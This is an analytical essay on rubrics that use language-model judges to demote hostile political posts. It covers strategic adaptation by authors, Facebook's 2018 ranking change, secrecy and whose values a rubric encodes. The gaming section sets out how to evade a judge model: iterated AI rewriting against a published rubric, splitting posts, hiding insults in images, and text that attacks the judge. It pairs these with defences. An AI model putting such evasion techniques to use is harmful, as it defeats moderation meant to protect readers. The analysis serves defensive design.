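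**Causal** failure happens when the proxy is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. A cold bath, for example, lowers a fever but leaves the infection alone. Similarly, if fear of the other party produces both dislike and a willingness to break rules, a feed that reduces only the dislike will leave that willingness unchanged. This failure has the most direct evidence of the four, since Voelkel and colleagues repeatedly lowered dislike without detectably changing antidemocratic attitudes. However, they used treatments other than reranking, and the feed experiments were too small to confirm that reranking works the same way.

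**Adversarial** failure requires other people with their own goals. Once a rubric determines who gets an audience, someone who wants to spread contempt for the other party has a reason to learn which kinds of contempt it fails to detect. This, too, is only a prediction for these rubrics. Participants in the field experiments were a tiny share of each platform's users, and the people whose posts they saw were writing for the ordinary rankings, so hardly anyone had a reason to write for the new ones.

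## What would people who post do once a rubric decides their reach?

If a platform ranked everybody's feed by a rubric, people whose posts lost readers would have a reason to write differently. Some might become less hostile, while others might only learn to get past the judge model. The field experiments gave hardly anyone such a reason, so they can't show how many would do either.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how often participants posted and replied. But no participant could gain or lose an audience by rewording a post. The researchers note that a platform would apply the ranking continuously instead of for a week. That might sustain the effect on readers, but it would give people who post time to learn what the ranking penalizes.

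Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, calls engagement ranking a "selection environment". The ranking rewards some messages, people who post learn what spreads, and the supply of posts available to everyone gradually changes. In his view, this is why ranking poses serious risks even though experiments can find mixed effects on readers' opinions.

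The same reasoning shows a limit of the usual experiment, in which the treatment and control groups read from one shared pool of posts. If a rubric made authors across a platform more civil, both groups would see the gentler posts, so comparing them would not reveal the improvement, and it would not reveal a rise in politely worded contempt either.

### Changing a post at a cost

Strategic classification is the study of decision rules whose subjects can change what the rule looks at. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) gives the example of college applicants, who may retake the SAT, switch schools or take easier classes to raise their grades. The standard model, which *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) sets out formally, has four steps:

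1. The decision-maker chooses a rule, and the people it applies to learn what it is.
2. Each person works out what a better result would be worth and what it would cost to get one.
3. If the gain exceeds the cost, the person makes the cheapest change that works.
4. The decision-maker applies the rule to the changed version, without seeing the original.

On a feed, an author edits a post when v × (r₂ − r₁) > c. Here r₁ and r₂ are the numbers of readers before and after the edit, v is how much the author values each reader, and c is what the author gives up by editing.

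An invented post reads, "Those ghouls across the aisle just voted to let our grandparents FREEZE. You can't trust anybody these days. I wouldn't let one of them through my front door, and anyone who cuts a deal with them is a traitor."

The author takes out the insults and exaggeration: "The other party voted on Tuesday to end heating assistance. Its supporters knew that old people would go cold and decided it was worth it. I don't want people like that in my home."

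The table scores both versions by hand against the 2024 prompts, which demote a post with at least four yeses out of eight.

| Factor | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | Yes | Yes |
| Social distance | Yes | Yes |
| Biased evaluation of politicized facts | Yes | Yes |
| Social distrust | Yes | No |
| Opposition to bipartisan cooperation | Yes | No |
| The three factors on undemocratic practices, candidates and violence | No | No |
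| Count | 5 | 3 |

The original post would drop 250 places from fifth in the feed under the formula used on X, further than most participants scrolled in a day. The edited version would stay fifth, though it still says that the other party's supporters knowingly let old people suffer.

Suppose the edit takes two minutes and raises the post's audience from 50 to 1,000. If the author would spend a minute of work to gain 100 readers, the 950 extra readers are worth nine and a half minutes, so the author would make the edit.

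Edits made to satisfy the rubric don't always harm the feed. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) points out that adaptation hurts the decision-maker only when the original deserved to fail. If the rubric wrongly demotes a voter's angry post about a stolen election, and the voter rewrites it calmly to get it seen, the edit corrects the ranking's mistake. But the voter still has to hide justified anger because of that mistake.

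The model helps with reasoning about incentives but can't forecast what a particular platform's users would do. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) says that the literature "remains far from being applicable in real social settings", and *Beyond Rational Illusion* criticizes the assumption that people respond rationally. People may also dislike a tactic for reasons other than the time it takes, and a ranking that rewards it favours those who don't mind using it. In The Wayfinder's *The Algorithm Is Your Asshole Boyfriend*, a writer with just under 2,500 Instagram followers lists what she has tried to increase her reach, including meme carousels, a song parody and whispery voice-overs. She also lists what she refuses to do, such as writing clickbait headlines or posting claims she can't support.

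### Gaming and improvement

A response to a societal ranking is not always manipulation, because the ranking presumably exists partly to make public discussion less hostile. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) distinguishes effort spent on gaming from effort spent on self-improvement. The earlier formula s = h + e, where s is a post's score, h its real harm and e the model's error, gives a simple version of this distinction for feeds, in which improvement lowers h and gaming lowers e.

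An author's sincerity doesn't matter under this definition. Someone who privately despises the other party but posts a fair account of its heating policy has improved the feed, because readers see only the post.

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, a person divides effort among several activities, each of which raises or lowers the features that the evaluator can see. A rule can't encourage an activity if some mix of other activities takes less effort and does at least as well on every scored feature. For example, if a rubric penalizes only insults, then deleting insults improves the score at least as much as learning about the other side's reasons would, and takes less work. A rubric that also rewarded an accurate statement of those reasons would offer authors points that they couldn't earn by deleting words.

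But the designer also has to know what affects readers. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, prove that any procedure for designing rules that encourage improvement must solve a causal inference problem. For hostile posts, the question is whether removing the word "ghouls" makes readers less hostile or only makes the post sound better. Researchers could test this by showing random groups of readers different versions of the same post. The experiments so far changed whole feeds, so they don't answer this question.

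The way people who post respond to a rubric could turn its success into a failure. Suppose the original heating post lowers each reader's feelings towards the other party by four degrees, and the edited one lowers them by three. The table multiplies each figure by the number of readers.

| Situation | Readers | Degrees per reader | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric, original post | 1,000 | 4 | 4,000 |
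| Rubric, author doesn't adapt | 50 | 4 | 200 |
| Rubric, author edits the post | 1,000 | 3 | 3,000 |

A test with people who don't adapt their posts would show a 95% reduction in harm, but the platform would get only a 25% reduction. That is still better than having no rubric. But if the calmer version persuaded more people and cooled each of them by five degrees, the total would be 5,000 and the rubric would make things worse.

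People who stop writing hostile posts might still get as many likes and reposts. In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues found that AAPA posts got no more engagement than moderate political posts, although the people who write the two kinds of post may differ in other ways.

### What each criterion invites

Different criteria encourage different edits, and for some of them the cheap edit is also the right one.

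| Criterion | Cheap way to avoid it | Change that would help readers |
|---|---|---|
| Name-calling (2023 prompts) | Turn the insult into a polite accusation | Drop the accusation or give evidence for it |
| Partisan animosity | Post only true stories that make the other party look bad | Criticize the decision instead of everyone who votes for the party |
| Support for undemocratic practices or violence | Hint at it with a question, such as "Should this result really stand?" | Stop advocating it |
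| Social distrust | Delete the remark that nobody can be trusted | The same deletion |
| Biased evaluation of politicized facts | Add a token sentence from the other side | Include the facts that most trouble one's own side |

The tone criteria in the 2023 prompts seem the easiest to game, because an author can change tone without changing the claim. Support for violence is harder to disguise, because followers still have to recognize it. If a hint is vague enough to get past a good judge, many readers may miss it too, and the rubric will still have reduced the number of people who understand the message.

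Coded spelling is an older form of evasion. TikTok users, for instance, write "unalive" for "kill", hoping to avoid automated moderation. This works best against lists of forbidden words. The familiar codes probably appear many times in a language model's training data, so users would need to keep inventing new ones.

Authors can also exploit how the software applies the criteria. Piccardi and colleagues scored only the text of a post, so an author could move the insults into an image. Even more simply, an author could avoid the cut-off at four by publishing the original heating post in two halves. The first half, about freezing grandparents and trusting nobody, gets three yeses, for animosity, distrust and biased facts. The second half, about the front door and the traitors, also gets three, for animosity, distance and opposition to cooperation. Neither half reaches four, so both keep their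 places without the author changing a word. If the platform instead subtracted a fixed amount for each yes, splitting the post would raise the total penalty from five units to six.

A rubric can also reward good qualities, as the Uprank Bridging ranking did with compassion and reasoning. Promoting compassion gives people a reason to post a touching story instead of a recipe, whereas demoting hostility doesn't. Some people may therefore make up touching stories, such as ones about Democrats and Republicans rescuing each other from floods.

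### Facebook's 2018 change

The best-documented precedent is Facebook's Meaningful Social Interactions score, which *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes from internal company documents. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30. Mark Zuckerberg said the change to the feed would strengthen bonds between users. The documents also show that the company wanted to reverse a decline in comments and other engagement.

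Later that year Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking encouraged publishers to produce divisive material. He cited his own site's list "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 16,000 comments. Many came from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race, but if every comment had counted as significant, they would have had the same weight in the ranking as 480,000 likes. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

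Political parties told Facebook much the same. According to an internal report from April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative, explicitly because of the change. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "ultimately 'you use what works'".

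These admissions are more credible because they go against the parties' own interest, but they also let the parties blame Facebook for their own attacks. Independent data only partly match them. Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender, analyzed Polish parties' official pages and found that negative posts became more likely to receive many shares after 2018, according to a Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes (2021). But Civic Platform, the main opposition party, seems to have turned negative in 2015, when it lost elections and before Facebook changed the ranking. Law and Justice, the governing party, became more positive on its main page after 2018. Batorski's data left out unofficial pages, where much of the fighting takes place.

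The evidence that the ranking changed which posts spread is therefore stronger than the evidence that it changed what parties wrote. A ranking can change which posts spread without anyone adapting, since people who already write in the favoured style gain readers. A later American study may show this. According to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*, shares of local Republican parties' posts doubled relative to those of local Democratic parties in the first half of 2019, although the Democrats posted more often. The researchers say it's difficult to know whether the ranking was the cause.

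Facebook's attempt to undo some of the damage is closer to what a hostility rubric would do. By October 2020 it had cut the weight of an angry reaction from five to zero. Tomasz Grabarczyk, who ran social media for the far-right Polish party Confederation, told the Post that his party hadn't noticed much effect. This is only one party's impression, and comments still counted, so people who post could keep gaining reach by making others angry enough to argue.

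Grabarczyk also said that the party stayed close to the "border" at which moderators might act against its posts for hate speech. The standard model predicts that people will treat a cut-off this way, so a rubric that demotes posts at four yeses could lead to many posts with three.

### Who adapts most?

Politicians may be less responsive to engagement than the Facebook documents suggest. *Does User Engagement Shape Congressional Candidates' Issue Agendas on Twitter?* (Ramaswamy and Bailey, 2026) examines more than 3.4 million tweets by American candidates in the 2020 and 2022 elections. Tweets about divisive issues such as guns, abortion and race got far more engagement than tweets about the economy or health care, which mattered more to voters. Candidates still mostly discussed the issues voters cared about, and those who gained the most engagement from divisive topics were no more likely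 than others to raise them.

Part of the explanation is that each additional tweet on a divisive issue brought less extra engagement. Ramaswamy and Bailey also suggest that candidates stay close to voters' priorities because they have to answer to them. But the study measured topics, not tone, and a candidate can keep talking about health care while becoming nastier about it. Research on tone is more worrying. Brady and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, found that people who get likes and shares for expressing outrage tend to express more of it later.

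People who post for money have fewer reasons to hold back. X pays some authors a share of advertising revenue. Soave (2026) reports in *Elon Musk Should Let Nikita Bier Fix Revenue Sharing on X* that when X began showing users' countries of origin, some popular accounts posing as American patriots turned out to be run from Africa and Asia, especially Nigeria and Pakistan. In March 2026, X announced that its payments would give more weight to views from an author's own region.

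Accounts that post racist content only for money might adapt easily to a hostility rubric. They have no attachment to those posts and would presumably write kinder ones if those paid better. Committed partisans want to keep their accusations, so they may work hard to game the rubric by rewording their posts to score well without becoming less hostile.

### When rewriting costs almost nothing

Language models lower c, the effort an edit takes. In the heating example, a two-minute edit was worth making only if it gained more than 200 readers. If a model does the work in three seconds, the threshold falls to five. Nearly everyone then has reason to adapt their posts, when previously only parties and publishers did.

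A published rubric also works well as instructions for a model that rewrites posts. Someone could paste it in, ask for versions that keep the accusation but get fewer than four yeses, and have a second model score the results. If each version has a 30% chance of passing, ten independent attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one that passes. This search tends to select versions that the judge misreads. The Hatebench study found that hate speech detectors already do worse on text from newer models.

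AI has made content easy to generate, and people already use it to pursue other rewards. The Spanish fact-checking foundation Maldita found hundreds of TikTok accounts, across 18 countries, posting AI-generated videos of protests that never happened. *How to Get Paid to Polarize on TikTok* (Hendrix, 2026) describes accounts with no discernible political motive. Their owners wanted enough followers to qualify for TikTok's payments or to sell the accounts. This shows how fast the supply of posts can grow when there is a reward, though it doesn't measure how well people can rewrite hostile posts to pass a rubric.

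Jia and colleagues suggest building societal objective functions into the box where people write posts, to encourage them to reflect on the values they express. A warning that a draft attacks all of the other party's supporters could lead one author to reconsider and another to try different wording. The researchers also warn that people could attack the judge model through text in a post, so developers need safeguards.

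### Making gaming harder

One defence is to replace the sharp cut-off with one drawn at random for each post from two, three, four and five yeses. A post with five yeses would always move down, one with three would move down half the time, and one with a single yes never would. The edited heating post could therefore still move down with three yeses. Its author could lower the risk by editing it down to two, or remove the risk by editing it down to one. The platform could publish the odds without weakening the defence. But two identical posts could be treated differently, and the people who posted them would have reason to resent that.

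Subtracting a penalty for each yes has a similar effect without the lottery. But *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) reviews a result that nonlinear rules can do better than weighted sums like this one when people differ in how their effort affects the features a rule measures.

Platforms can also keep changing the criteria. In August 2026 Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said the company had recently multiplied the weight of predicted replies by 15 for friends' posts, because angry replies to other people's posts had been filling feeds with ragebait. He claimed a large reduction in ragebait, but Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* included its reporter's reply that his own feed suggested otherwise. Frequent changes also hurt honest authors. More than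 a dozen publishing executives told Hagey and Horwitz that years of shifting policies had convinced them they couldn't rely on Facebook for traffic.

A third option is to use several judge models and demote a post if any of them flags it. If a rewrite has a 30% chance of getting past each of three independent judges, it has only a 2.7% chance of getting past all three. At least one of ten attempts then succeeds about 24% of the time, but with a hundred attempts, which may cost very little, that rises to about 94%. Using more judges also demotes more harmless posts. If each judge wrongly flags 10% of them, the three together flag 27%. Real judges make many of the same mistakes, which reduces both the added protection and the added false flags. If the rubric omits calm calls to overturn an election, adding judges won't help catch them.

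Scoring authors over many posts makes a single clever edit less useful. X already does something similar with payments. *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that since July 2026 X has used Grok to remove accounts from its revenue-sharing programme if they solicit engagement. Scoring over longer periods can also favour improvement. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) describes a model by Harris and colleagues in which real improvements carry over to later rounds and gaming has to start again each time. An author who learns to describe opponents fairly will find the next post easier to write, whereas one who disguises contempt has to disguise it again. Automatic rewriting weakens this advantage by making each disguise nearly effortless.

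Author-level scores also magnify systematic errors. If a judge misreads a dialect or penalizes justified anger, the author loses reach on every post, including the harmless ones. People can also buy a good record, as the trade in TikTok accounts shows.

The most direct defence against gaming is to measure readers' reactions instead of the text. A platform could regularly show random readers some posts that pass the rubric and ask how they feel about the other party. If the average rubric score keeps improving but readers' reactions don't, authors are probably gaming the rubric. A sudden surplus of posts with exactly three yeses would be another warning sign.

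Such checks help only if the company acts on them. Facebook's data scientists surveyed users in the summer of 2018 and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. In spring 2020, the company stopped boosting civic and health posts for being likely to spread through long chains of reshares, after early tests showed that removing this boost reduced false content. Zuckerberg would not extend the change broadly if it reduced engagement.

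### Should the rubric be secret?

Keeping the rubric secret makes it harder to find edits that increase a post's reach, but people still have an incentive to look for them. X said it withheld the systems in which Grok predicts rule-breaking to stop people writing for them. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* notes that people still try to improve their results when they can't see the rule, as the writer in The Wayfinder did for years on Instagram.

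A secret rubric also affects authors unequally. A political party with a professional social media team can post many versions of a message, compare their reach and work out roughly what the rubric penalizes. Someone who posts twice a week can't test it this way, and may stop writing about politics after hearing a rumour that the platform punishes political anger, even if the rubric wouldn't have penalized their posts.

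The conflict with public accountability is harder to avoid. The public debate that Bernstein and colleagues want can't happen if nobody outside the company has seen the criteria. A platform could let people know what counts against them by publishing the rubric, the weights, the judge models' error rates and the odds of any random cut-off, and keep back only the fresh posts it uses to test for gaming.

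Publishing the prompts would make some gaming easier, but it would also let outsiders find faults in them, as anyone can with the 2023 prompts. If a platform kept its prompts secret, well-funded campaigns could still learn by trial and error that calm wording gets through, while voters whose angry replies disappeared would have no rule to cite when they complained.

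## Whose values does a prosocial rubric state?

If a platform published its rubric, people could see what counted against their posts, but they could still ask why the people who wrote it were entitled to decide. Researchers call a ranking prosocial when they design it to benefit society as well as the user, which requires a judgment about what benefits society. For the AAPA rubric, that judgment came from a few research teams and one company.

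### Who decided what

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Which eight attitudes to measure | The organisers of the 2024 megastudy |
| To use those attitudes as a goal for a feed | Jia and colleagues |
| What each attitude looks like in a post | Two members of their team |
| Which posts count as political | Piccardi and colleagues, using the Pew Research Center's definition |
| That four yeses out of eight move a post down, and how far | Piccardi and colleagues |
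| How the judge model understands the words | OpenAI, which trained it |

Jia and colleagues explain that OpenAI trained GPT-4 first to predict text and then to fit its answers to human preferences. Those preferences may affect what the model counts as animosity, and neither research team chose the people who supplied them.

Jia and colleagues also say that a "nationally-representative pool" of social scientists conducted the megastudy. But outsiders proposed only its treatments, not the attitudes it measured, and a group that represents social scientists doesn't represent voters.

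Jia and colleagues write that their method doesn't settle which values a platform encodes or who chooses them, and they advise companies to keep consulting ethicists, policymakers and community groups.

### The case for the researchers

Jia and colleagues argue that borrowing from social science is more productive than starting over. Other scholars have had a chance to criticize the measures they borrowed, which is a good reason to prefer their rubric to one that a product team writes from scratch. But the megastudy didn't measure whether people think a platform should demote posts that express the eight attitudes.

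Piccardi and colleagues describe the eight attitudes as "bipartisan threats" to democracy. This could mean that supporters of either party can hold them, or that supporters of both parties regard them as threats. The survey questions fit the first meaning well. For example, some people get a question about whether Joe Biden lawfully won in 2020, and others get one about whether Donald Trump did in 2016.

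There is less evidence for the second meaning. Jia and colleagues cite a survey in which over 80% of each party's members worried that the country was growing more divided. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) cites another in which American adults said that platforms shouldn't amplify hostility towards other groups. These surveys support the part of the rubric about animosity, but they don't show that both parties object to the other seven attitudes. Two people who worry equally about division can still disagree about whether a politician who refuses to work with the other party is threatening democracy or keeping a promise to voters.

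The ranking also seemed to affect both parties alike, but the experiment was unlikely to detect a difference between them unless it was large. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans and called the effect "consistent and bipartisan". Zaske (2026) told the public the same in *Social Media Research Tool Lowers the Political Temperature*. About two-thirds of the participants were Democrats, and the estimated effect of demotion had a standard error of about one degree, which implies a standard error of roughly 2.1 degrees for the difference between the parties. The experiment therefore had a good chance of finding a difference only if the true one was at least about six degrees, nearly three times the average effect. If demotion warmed Democrats by 2.8 degrees and Republicans by only 0.8, the average would still be 2.1, and the researchers would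 probably have missed the gap.

Few participants objected to the demotions, but a platform that demotes posts invisibly can't treat a lack of complaints as permission. On PolitiFeed, people whose feed blurred posts behind a warning were much more likely than people with the engagement feed to feel that the platform threatened free expression (d = .72). Downranking the same kind of post did not provoke this reaction. On X, about 74% of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience. Complaints of censorship seem to depend partly on whether people can see that someone has judged a post.

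### Who gets moved down?

All this evidence concerns readers, but a ranking also affects the authors whose posts it demotes. In the experiment on X, the software moved down an average of 85 posts per participant per day. If half of the 727 participants were in the treatment group, this comes to about 217,000 demotions in a week, counting a post once for each feed in which it was moved down. The readers had agreed to take part and received $20. The authors had no choice about taking part, although losing a few hundred possible readers would have affected each of them very little.

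On a whole platform, the burden on authors would be much larger, and one party's supporters might bear more of it. Piccardi and colleagues report that AAPA posts made up 34.25% of the political posts in Republicans' feeds and 28.54% in Democrats' feeds. These figures group posts by who received them, not who wrote them, so they don't show whether one party's supporters would bear more. Equal effects on readers wouldn't show this either, because the same feeds could place very different burdens on each party's authors.

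In the invented cases below, each party's supporters see 100 political posts, 80 of them from their own side. The feed totals are rounded from the real ones.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AAPA posts by Republicans in Republicans' feeds | 29 of 80 | 24 of 80 |
| AAPA posts by Democrats in Republicans' feeds | 5 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| AAPA posts by Democrats in Democrats' feeds | 21 of 80 | 24 of 80 |
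| AAPA posts by Republicans in Democrats' feeds | 8 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| AAPA share of Republicans' feeds | 34% | 34% |
| AAPA share of Democrats' feeds | 29% | 29% |
| Share of Republicans' posts demoted | 37% | 29% |
| Share of Democrats' posts demoted | 26% | 34% |

The second case could arise if X tended to show Republicans the Democratic posts most likely to infuriate them. To find out which case is closer to the truth, researchers would have to identify the post authors' parties and count the demotions for each. Divisions other than party also matter. Jia and colleagues warn that societal rankings may affect communities unevenly and that attempts at algorithmic fairness have sometimes failed marginalized groups.

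### From a valid measure to a goal

The argument that experts may write the rubric has roughly these steps:

1. Social scientists have a valid measure of antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity.
2. These attitudes harm democracy.
3. Demoting posts that express them weakens the attitudes.
4. Therefore, a platform should demote those posts.

Jia and colleagues, and Bernstein and colleagues in their commentary, come closest to holding this view, though both groups want other people involved in the choice. Earlier sections raised doubts about each of the first three steps, but even if all three are true, the fourth doesn't follow. It also requires a judgment that the benefit justifies showing some people's posts to fewer readers, and a reason why the researchers or the platform may make that judgment for everyone.

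Construct validity concerns what a score measures. Checking the measure more carefully won't show whether lowering the score is desirable, just as checking that an office thermometer is accurate won't show whether to turn up the heating.

Jia and colleagues chose this construct because it is broad and was recently tested. Those are good reasons to prefer it to other measures of the same thing, but they don't show that a feed should serve this goal before others. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), an earlier paper by Stray and others, lists more than 30 values that a feed might serve, including well-being, freedom of expression and civic engagement. Experts from several fields compiled the list and can suggest ways to measure each value, but a good measure of civic engagement doesn't make civic engagement more important than free expression.

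Expertise still matters a great deal for the first three steps. Some of the experiments described earlier suggest that hostility between the parties doesn't weaken support for democratic rules. If so, voters who choose to reduce hostility in order to protect those rules will be disappointed, and researchers are the right people to tell them. But researchers have no similar advantage in deciding how much lost reach a given gain is worth.

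### Cases where the score is right

In 1850 politicians from both main American parties passed a compromise over slavery, including a law that made free states help return people who had escaped. Abolitionists denounced the deal. If they had posted on X, a judge model using the 2024 prompts would have correctly marked their posts as opposing bipartisan cooperation. If an abolitionist had written that the deal's supporters were slave-catchers and that he refused to sit beside them in church, the model could also have marked the post for animosity, social distance and a political stance on a controversial issue, which would have been enough to move it down the feed.

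Each yes would follow from a fair reading of the prompt, so a better judge model would only find more of these posts. An abolitionist who calmly refused to compromise would also get a yes for opposing cooperation, so the problem is not limited to justified anger. A platform could exempt protest movements with a just cause, but someone would have to decide which causes are just, and no survey instrument measures that.

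A different problem arises when one party breaks democratic norms more often than the other. In an invented example, each party's supporters write 1,000 posts. Sixty of party A's posts and 20 of party B's support ignoring court rulings. The judge model catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Correct demotions | Wrongful demotions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 54 | 47 | 101 |
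| Party B | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Party B, after the platform evens out the totals | 18 | 83 | 101 |

Party A's supporters have more posts demoted, but the judge treats the two sides alike. If the platform responds to complaints of bias by flagging more of party B's posts, it can make the totals equal, as in the last row, but party B's supporters then face far more wrongful demotions. Equal totals are therefore a poor test of fairness when the two sides behave differently. Equal error rates are a better test, though supporters of the two parties may disagree about which demotions were errors.

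This also weakens the claim that the rubric is legitimate because both parties recognize the threats. If the rubric needs continuing approval from both parties, a party that gains from ignoring the courts can block the criterion that penalizes it by withdrawing its approval. If the rubric doesn't need that approval, its legitimacy can't come from it.

The third case is a country where nearly everyone votes for the party of their own ethnic group. There, "dislike for opposing partisans" amounts to ethnic hatred, and demoting it may be more urgent than in the United States. But other criteria become dangerous. Suppose the majority's government has driven thousands of minority members out of their homes. A minority politician who refuses to join that government counts as opposing cooperation between parties. A post that describes only the expulsions might be marked as presenting political facts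 one-sidedly. The government could require platforms to use the American rubric, pointing out that respected scientists wrote it, and much of what the rubric suppressed would be the minority's complaints.

Jia and colleagues note that their results may differ outside the United States. The measure itself is also in doubt there, because local researchers would need to test whether the eight attitudes belong together. In a country with six parties, they would first have to decide which parties count as "opposing". Even after that, someone would have to choose which of the attitudes to discourage.

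### Should anyone write one?

Such cases might suggest that nobody has the right to write a prosocial rubric. Jia and colleagues accept that all citizens in a democracy have an equal right to express their opinions, citing *Digital Technology and Democratic Theory* (Bernholz, Landemore and Reich, 2021). Someone could take this premise further than they do and argue that a prosocial rubric makes some opinions less visible for reasons that the people who hold them reject. If nobody has the authority to do this to fellow citizens, platforms should not use such rubrics.

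Jia and colleagues reply that no platform can show every post, so any ranking makes some opinions less visible. A platform that drops its rubric still has to order posts somehow, and ranking them by engagement or by time has the same effect. Chronological order, for example, favours people who post often.

This reply is sound but incomplete. Sorting posts by time doesn't require assessing whether an opinion is harmful, while a judge model with the AAPA prompts makes that assessment for every political post it reads. Someone can reasonably accept an uneven result from a rule that ignores content and still object to a rule that evaluates it. This objection supports chronological feeds, but it supports the engagement-ranked feeds that large platforms use only if engagement ranking also ignores what people stand for.

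### Does engagement ranking already favour some values?

Bernstein and colleagues, Jia and colleagues, and *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) all argue that it does, whatever the platform intends. Their case for stating values openly goes like this:

1. Every ranked feed favours some values over others.
2. Engagement ranking does so without saying which.
3. People can criticize and correct values that a platform has stated.
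4. Therefore, stating the values is a gain.

The most direct evidence for the first two steps comes from *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, *PNAS*, August 2026). The researchers recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants filled in a questionnaire based on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of 19 basic human values, such as tradition, caring and hedonism. A browser extension collected posts from the accounts they followed and from their For You feeds. A language model trained on human ratings then identified the values each post expressed, so the researchers could see which values made a followed account's post more likely to reach the For You feed.

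X was more likely to promote posts that expressed respect for rules, the security of society, and tradition. It was less likely to promote posts about caring, dependability, concern for people everywhere, and nature. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* suggests that engagement may favour individualistic values, and Epstein and colleagues found a slight tendency of that kind overall. But the values X amplified most, which they group as conservation, are collectivist.

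They then compared these patterns with what each participant said they valued. The table gives rank correlations, where a negative number means that values ranked high in one ranking tend to be ranked low in the other.

| Compared with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values that X amplified | −.229 | −.041 |
| Values that X amplified, in a replication | −.199 | .037 |
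| Values in posts that users liked | .254 | .222 |
| Values in posts that users reposted | .408 | .284 |
| Values in posts that users replied to | −.070 | .056 |

People generally followed accounts that shared their values, with an average correlation of .302 and no difference between the parties. X's selection from those accounts ran slightly against their values, especially for Democrats. Participants noticed some of this. Democrats thought the feed fit their values less well than Republicans thought it fit theirs, but both groups overestimated the fit.

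Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People tend to like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to posts that annoy them. In 2023, X weighted replies much more heavily than likes. If Democrats argue more with posts they dislike, X may learn to show them more of those posts.

This explanation is plausible but rests on little data. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, and the researchers had value labels for 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. If the same share of those were replies, there were only about 65. The paper says that the mechanism still needs a causal test. The researchers were less careful in *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, their article for a general audience in Fast Company Middle East, where they called the weight on replies "the smoking gun". They also wrote that the amplified posts are over four times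 as misaligned for Democrats as for Republicans, but that ratio doesn't mean much because the replication found a slight positive match for Republicans. Epstein was more cautious in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), where he said that X may simply contain more right-wing posts.

The day after the paper came out, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, replied that its account of the feed was "no longer true" because of the change to reply weights described earlier. If he is right, the study describes an older version of X. But his reply supports the first two steps of the argument. By his account, X had been promoting posts that made people angry, and the company reduced the number of those posts by changing a weight, without any public debate about which values the feed should favour.

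Other research suggests that engagement ranking isn't neutral. Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026) describes an experiment with nearly 5,000 X users in which switching on the For You feed seemed to move people towards more conservative opinions. The effect lasted after they returned to chronological order. Platforms also can't easily defend the result as what users want, because Milli and colleagues found that Twitter users only slightly preferred the engagement feed overall and were less likely to prefer the political tweets it selected.

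### What stating the values settles

Values are easier to examine when they are stated. A reader can find the faults in the 2023 prompts by reading them, but researchers needed hundreds of volunteers, a browser extension and a specially trained language model to find out which values X's weights promoted.

But this is an argument for openness, not for any particular rubric. X could publish the values its weights promote without changing the weights. A company's bad choices don't give a group of researchers the right to choose instead. Calling the new ranking "prosocial" may also discourage objections, because anyone who opposes it seems to oppose society's interests.

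The *PNAS* results also concern the values of individual users, which may conflict with a societal goal. Someone who values dominance might get a hostile feed that matches their values. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds showing people only their own values would be "a very scary and dark reality". In Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), Michael Bernstein, the senior author of the *PNAS* study and of the experiment on X, says that feeds should "mend social disagreements rather than make them worse". Many people would agree with him, though the abolitionists of 1850, who wanted to make a disagreement worse, might not have. This is his view of what feeds are for, and the study did not test it.

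Epstein and colleagues end by asking whether feeds should follow the values of their designers, of the average user or of each user separately. They cite *Artificial intelligence, values, and alignment* (2020), in which the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that the central task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than to discover which moral principles are true. On this view, a rubric needs reasons that the people whose posts it demotes could accept, and a validated measure can't provide those reasons.

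Some of the eight attitudes meet that standard better than others. If a platform demotes someone for threatening the other party's canvassers, it can point out that the same rule protects canvassers on that person's own side. If it demotes someone for opposing a compromise, it can point out that the rule also applies to the other side, but that doesn't answer someone who thinks both sides are sometimes right to refuse.

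## Can users or the public write the rubric instead?

If researchers have no special right to choose a feed's goal, the people who read the feed could choose it instead. Each user could set a personal goal, or the public could agree on a shared one. A platform could also leave the goal unstated and promote whatever people on opposite sides both approve of. Partisan animosity is a hard case for all three approaches because much of its harm falls on people other than the reader. Someone may enjoy posts insulting the other party even though the posts harm that party's supporters.

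### Nineteen values, each with a slider

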